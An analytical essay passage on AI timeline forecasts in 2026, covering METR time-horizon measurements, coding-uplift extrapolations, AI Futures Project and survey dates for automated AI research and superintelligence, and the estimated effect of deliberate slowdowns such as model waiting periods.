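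*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, instead predicted that growth in horizons, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' compute. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

The time-horizon scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, which is within this easier range. The 89-day doubling time includes progress through that range, so later doublings may take longer.

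### Why the newest models are harder to measure

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. Its revised set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Small choices in the analysis also matter more for recent models. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that spring, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

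The doubling time of METR's time horizons is easier to estimate than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are.

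*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents METR's response, a new set of tests that includes far longer tasks. Timing people on these tasks is expensive. If three experts each attempt a 40-hour task, METR has to pay for 120 hours of work, and a year-long task would cost three annual salaries. Most of the human times are therefore estimates, and the working-week figure for Astra depends heavily on them.

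A longer set of coding tasks also wouldn't measure what models are still bad at. METR added tasks that need judgement, including one in which models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff to use. A year earlier, every model's work on this task had been "clearly below the bar", according to Faisal. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", but the staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

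Models are clearly getting better at designing evaluations. But METR has only a few tasks like this, and nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. Matt Putz of METR said such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". This could bias forecasts, because forecasters tend to extrapolate the abilities that have a trend line, and the abilities without one may take the longest.

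### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals. The people it times are new to each task, like a contractor on the first day. An employee who already knew the project would need less than two hours for a task that METR rates at two hours. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

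In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between METR's chart and real work, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

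If the gap stayed at 33-fold, ordinary work would lag METR's tests by five doublings, or about 18 months at the recent pace. Naam argues that the gap is widening, and Faisal reports that it has roughly tripled since June. If it keeps widening, the delay would grow too, and a date based on METR's chart could be years too early for ordinary work.

However, an 80% success rate is a demanding standard for real requests. Suppose 15% of them fail regardless of length, because somebody described the job badly or the agent couldn't open a file. To succeed at 80% overall, the agent has to complete 94% of the rest. This reduces the 80% horizon on the invented curve from about eight hours to 1.6 hours. A human assistant might also fail some of that 15%.

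The gap looks smaller at lower reliability. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Assuming a curve of the same steepness, that rise equals 1.75 doublings in seven months, or one every four months, which is close to METR's pace. Researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so this is only a rough check. But agents could well be improving quickly at difficult real work while still being unreliable at short jobs.

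### How the AI Futures Project dates an automated coder

The AI Futures Model includes the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, which a straight extrapolation leaves out. It projects growth in effective compute, driven partly by AI's contribution to research. In the model, an automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level.

At first the group set that level with METR's time horizons. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project cut its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Eli Lifland). Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of the shorter doubling time and his lower target. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

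In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged two big weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasts also vary enormously depending on whether forecasters expect the doublings to get faster. In August the group therefore added two other ways to set the required level, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue.

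Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the group extrapolates the amount above 1. A simple version needs only three numbers, and Kokotajlo's estimates in August were:

- an uplift of 2 at the time
- a doubling of the amount above 1 every five months
- an uplift of 20 for an automated coder

The amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

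The starting uplift was very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 but probably underestimated it, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The same calculation gives May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

The five-month doubling time also came partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because one of the models was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo raised it to five out of deference to colleagues. As Lifland and colleagues point out, exaggeration by staff wouldn't distort the trend if they always exaggerated equally, but they may get more enthusiastic with each new model.

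Uplift is still a better basis for a date than the time horizon, because it concerns real work and its target is less of a guess. Raising that target from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the forecast date by less than four months.

With Kokotajlo's settings, all three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the forecasts still depended heavily on the authors' judgements. Although all three authors had access to the same model, their median dates for an automated coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

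### How METR's study of Anthropic changed the dates

Less than three months later, METR's study suggested that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI causing about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Two ways of calculating AI's contribution give that figure. If the causes add together, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and 2 / 1.2 = 1.67. If they multiply, AI's contribution is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74.

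In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Under his three numbers, coding uplift would rise from 2 in August to only about 2.5 by November, which helps explain the low probability. If AI sped up all research work by that much, not just coding, software would improve about 1.65 times as fast, by Ryan Greenblatt's formula. If software accounts for half to two thirds of progress, overall progress would then be 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. To reach 1.7, AI would have to make researchers roughly four or five times as productive.

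The group responded with a filtered version of its model and several simple extrapolations of when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | What it extends | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent improvement at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
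| Uplift per ECI point | The extra help that each added point of capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Filtered model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods based on research taste, automation levels and labour uplift leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates could be too late. The dates agree partly because most of the methods depend on METR's study or on Anthropic's own data. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate, or if, as Tadepalli argues, extra compute for experiments explains much of the acceleration, several of these dates should move later.

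For the filtered model, the group runs its simulation many times with different assumptions and keeps only the runs in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matches METR's estimate. In the median remaining run, a SAR arrives in February 2027. If the group also requires a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date gets later, because AI's contribution grows more slowly in those runs.

February 2027 is the least convincing of these dates. The runs that produce it come from the extreme end of the model's range. Filtering also assumes that METR's estimate is right, though METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3. If METR's finding was ten times as likely under a true AI speed-up of at least 1.7 as under a smaller one, someone who had fully trusted the original 4% should raise it to only about 29%.

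The surprise is also a reason to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with it but could not reach strong conclusions. Until they do, the simple extrapolations are probably a better guide, since at least their assumptions are clear.

### How well earlier forecasts did

*AI 2027* made predictions specific enough for its authors to check. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the forecast quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70–90%.

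The scenario came out in April 2025 and described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real dates would be somewhat later, because they expected growth in training compute and staff to slow.

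Some of the predictions behind the average were too high and others too low. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%. Both forecasts were too low on revenue. OpenAI's reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion in *AI 2027*, and the survey's respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

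The group also published a graph with the wrong time-horizon curve. Actual progress on 80% horizons was 66% as fast as that curve but 104% as fast as a typical run of the forecasting model with the scenario's timing. Critics who relied on the graph would have concluded that progress was well behind schedule, even though the model's forecast was almost exactly right on this measure.

In February the group also judged that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted. By November, METR's estimate implied that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR is right, *AI 2027* overestimated progress on benchmarks but underestimated the research speed-up, which matters most to its argument.

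Other careful forecasters erred in different directions at different times. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which was well below METR's estimate.

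In January 2026, Cotra's median prediction was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 was halfway to the median within weeks, and Astra's horizon of a working week is about 40 hours, roughly the level Cotra gave a 20% chance of being exceeded. Both Cotra and Greenblatt seem to have expected 2026 to resemble the recent past more than it did.

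Forecasters have been reasonably good at predicting measured quantities about a year ahead, often to within a factor of roughly two. They have been worse at predicting how much AI would help with research, which matters more to the case for an early date. Nobody has yet seen a SAR, so nobody knows whether forecasters can predict what happens after one.

### Which methods assume that gains are general

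The time-horizon method assumes generality most directly, at least when someone treats a one-year horizon as the ability to do a year of any job, which METR itself doesn't claim. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

This supports a milder assumption, that AI improves at the same rate in every field even though it is now better at some than others. If so, a field where AI's time horizon is 100 times shorter would be only 6.6 doublings behind, or two years at the recent pace. But that study also relied on benchmarks, some with less reliable data than METR's own, so it is weak evidence about work that only people can judge. Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would be evidence against even the milder assumption if he is right.

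Predicting when an automated coder will arrive requires fewer assumptions. A forecaster who uses time horizons has to assume only that skill at coding tests carries over to coding at work. One who uses coding uplift does not need even that assumption, because engineers report how much AI helps with their actual jobs. Revenue reflects what customers will pay for, but a company could earn a great deal from programmers alone, so revenue is not good evidence that AI can do other kinds of work either.

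The AI Futures Model's later dates, for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), do assume generality, because the model converts skill at AI research into general ability.

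## What the forecasts say now and how far they depend on this dispute

The forecasters who changed their minds in November 2026 mostly expect superintelligence, or something close to it, between 2027 and 2030. In a survey of experts that spring, the median date for AGI was 2050. These forecasters and experts are often predicting different milestones, and most of those who give early dates assume that nobody will deliberately slow development.

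In the spring, members of the forecasting group Sentinel gave median forecasts of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050 for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by November the group had moved its date from 2031 to about 2028. By mid-2026, about 1,900 people on Metaculus had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive. The survey of experts, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also included superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting other events.

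| Who | Milestone | Date or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues (AI Futures Project) | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues (AI Futures Project) | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | One in three within a year | Nothing slows development |
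| Mowshowitz | SAR | A little under 50% in 2027 | No slowdown |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | No slowdown or catastrophe (spring wording) |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | – |
| Tadepalli | TED-AI | Unlikely by the end of 2027 | – |
| Ege Erdil | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | – |
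| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | – |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | First general AI system | Median November 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, 25% by 2039 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 |

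The Metaculus date had moved a long way before METR's study of Anthropic. In late February 2026 the median was still April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the page. Metaculus forecasters also estimate how long superintelligence will take after a "weakly general" system, which they expected in September 2027. Their median was 28 months, which would put superintelligence in January 2030, but the middle half of the forecasts ranged from about eight months to almost ten years.

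Forecasts from 2025 now look slow. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened about a year after the forecast.

### Different milestones and different beliefs

The expert panel's date is late partly because of how the question defines AGI. The AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. That is a lower standard of skill than TED-AI's. But the AI must also cost no more than five times as much as a person to run, and it must be on sale, so a model that Anthropic used only internally wouldn't count. And the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

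The median of 2050 also assumes that this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and an overall median in the late 2050s. Erdil, who is usually counted among the sceptics, gives about the same 20% chance to an intelligence explosion by 2029, ten years earlier.

The definition can't explain all of this, though. The panel also forecast how important AI would be by 2040, a question that doesn't mention AGI. Experts gave an 11% chance that AI's impact would be comparable to the rise of humans, and 24% that it would be comparable to agriculture. Most people who expect superintelligence by 2030 would presumably give those two outcomes much higher probabilities.

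Experts also disagree when they answer the same question. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Timeline forecasts seem to depend a lot on how well forecasters think benchmark scores measure broader ability. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Both expected AGI about twenty years after that. If the length of tasks AI can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double more than 60 times in twenty years, so these forecasters must expect the trend to slow drastically or think it measures only a small part of what AGI requires.

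Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly attributes most of the difference between Lifland's timelines and those of the company Mechanize to disagreement about what benchmarks show. But people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress.

It is hard to tell how much of the thirteen-year gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil comes from their using different milestones rather than holding different beliefs. If Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 reflects a constant chance each year, his median for the explosion would be mid-2033, and the difference in milestones would explain about half the gap. But in the conversation that Patel published, Erdil put the chance at 10–20%. At 10%, his median would be 2040 or later, and the difference in milestones would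 explain none of the gap.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose there are two ways for superintelligence to arrive by the end of 2030. In the first, AI takes over AI research by the end of 2028, progress then accelerates greatly, and the gains spread to nearly all other fields in time. In the second, it arrives by another route, perhaps through steady progress with people still leading the research. Someone might give these chances:

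- AI takes over AI research by the end of 2028: 60%
- if so, progress accelerates greatly: 60%
- if both happen, the gains spread in time: 50%
- superintelligence arrives by another route: 5%

The total is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.05, or 23%. The next table changes one number at a time.

| What changes | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over research | 30% | 14% | 80% | 29% |
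| Progress accelerates | 20% | 11% | 80% | 29% |
| Gains spread in time | 10% | 9% | 90% | 37% |
| Another route | 2% | 20% | 10% | 28% |

The spread to other fields matters most here because it has the widest range. Doubling any of the first three numbers has the same effect on their product, so choosing different ranges could change their order of importance. One reason to make this range the widest is that METR and OpenAI have at least measured how much AI helps with research, whereas nobody has seen what a SAR would do in other fields. The second number matters more to the dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who mainly disagree about how far the acceleration would go.

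A low total for 2030 doesn't necessarily mean a long timeline. Someone who thinks the gains will take five years to spread would give a low number for 2030 and a much higher one for 2035.

The dispute over recent gains affects the first and third numbers together. The next table gives invented chances for each view. The chance of acceleration stays at 60% because limits such as chip supply apply however well AI reasons. The chance of the other route also stays the same, at 5%.

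| View of recent gains | AI takes over research | Gains spread in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning is growing fast | 75% | 85% | 43% |
| Gains are targeted, and each field needs its own practice | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| Gains are targeted, but AI research is checkable and its methods apply widely | 75% | 60% | 32% |

With these numbers, moving from the first view to the second would cut someone's estimate by about three quarters, while moving from the first to the third, which is close to Patel's position, would cut it by only a quarter. So the estimate depends less on whether current models reason generally than on whether AI research and the fields after it require general reasoning.

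### Whether forecasters updated too much in November

Tadepalli thinks they did. METR's study was about AI research, so in the example it bears mainly on the first number. Suppose the study raised that number from 40% to 60%, which is a large change. The total should then rise as follows:

| Chance that gains spread in time | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 9% |
| 50% | 17% | 23% |
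| 90% | 27% | 37% |

Someone who doubts that the gains will spread should therefore hardly change their forecast. Lifland and colleagues already expected the gains to spread, so their large update is at least consistent with their other beliefs.

Tadepalli also calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Some people posted that METR's report made them feel physically ill. But evidence against a large effect from AI also appeared that month, including OpenAI's survey of its researchers and the return of Google DeepMind's models to the top group. Forecasters who move their dates much earlier after evidence like METR's report should be willing to move them later after evidence like this.

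Updates that always go the same way are suspicious for a more general reason. If a forecaster can predict that next month's evidence will make their timeline shorter, they should shorten it now. Over many updates, a good forecaster's timeline should therefore sometimes get longer and sometimes get shorter.

One reply is that forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress and needed to correct for it. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected less than happened, with superforecasters and the public furthest off. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Williams gives the example of superforecasters who in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. People who discover an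 error like this should shorten their timelines, and several updates in the same direction may just mean that they corrected it gradually.

The AI Futures Project has also moved its forecasts in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model did, and its dates then got earlier during 2026. In August the group said it felt somewhat more confident in its forecasts, less than three months before METR's estimate surprised it. This history is better evidence that the group's forecasts are unstable than that they are biased toward early dates.

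Mowshowitz instead criticises the timing, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their progress. He worries about overreaction, but thinks it would be a clear mistake to treat the chance of superintelligence in 2027 as negligible.

The case for a large update to forecasts is much stronger for SAR, which METR's study directly addresses, than for superintelligence. In 2025, Greenblatt thought full automation of AI research before 2028 would mostly require a fairly large break from the trend. A doubling of Anthropic's pace could be the start of such a break, though extra compute for experiments may explain much of the doubling.

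### How a deliberate slowdown would change the dates

A forecast that assumes no slowdown differs from an overall forecast, which also accounts for the chance of one. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with a serious one. If they think a serious slowdown is 30% likely, their overall forecast is 38%.

The heads of AI companies have started to discuss slowing down. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. At the end of November, he proposed that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

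*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the effect of such waits. Both used the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

| Wait | Delay to SAR (Lifland) | Delay to TED-AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
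|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months* | 3.5–5 months* | 126 days |

\* For a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The delays grow as progress accelerates. If AI's contribution to research doubles every four months, a two-month-old model contributes about 71% as much as the newest one. If it doubles every month, the same model contributes only 25% as much. This is probably why the wait delays TED-AI more than SAR.

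Lifland's estimates for the longer wait are generous, since they assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. They are also medians of very wide ranges. In Lifland's modelling, Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run by six weeks has even less effect, a delay of about two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

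None of these measures would gain the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Their effect on the dates is also far smaller than the disagreements between forecasters. A delay of several years would need much stronger measures. Lifland thinks the US isn't far enough ahead of China to slow down for that long by itself. He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

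The best way to slow progress also depends on what is driving it. A waiting period works by making researchers use an older model, so it would slow progress less if AI contributes as little to Anthropic's acceleration as Tadepalli believes. A limit on companies' research compute, which Lifland prefers, would still work in that case and might work better.
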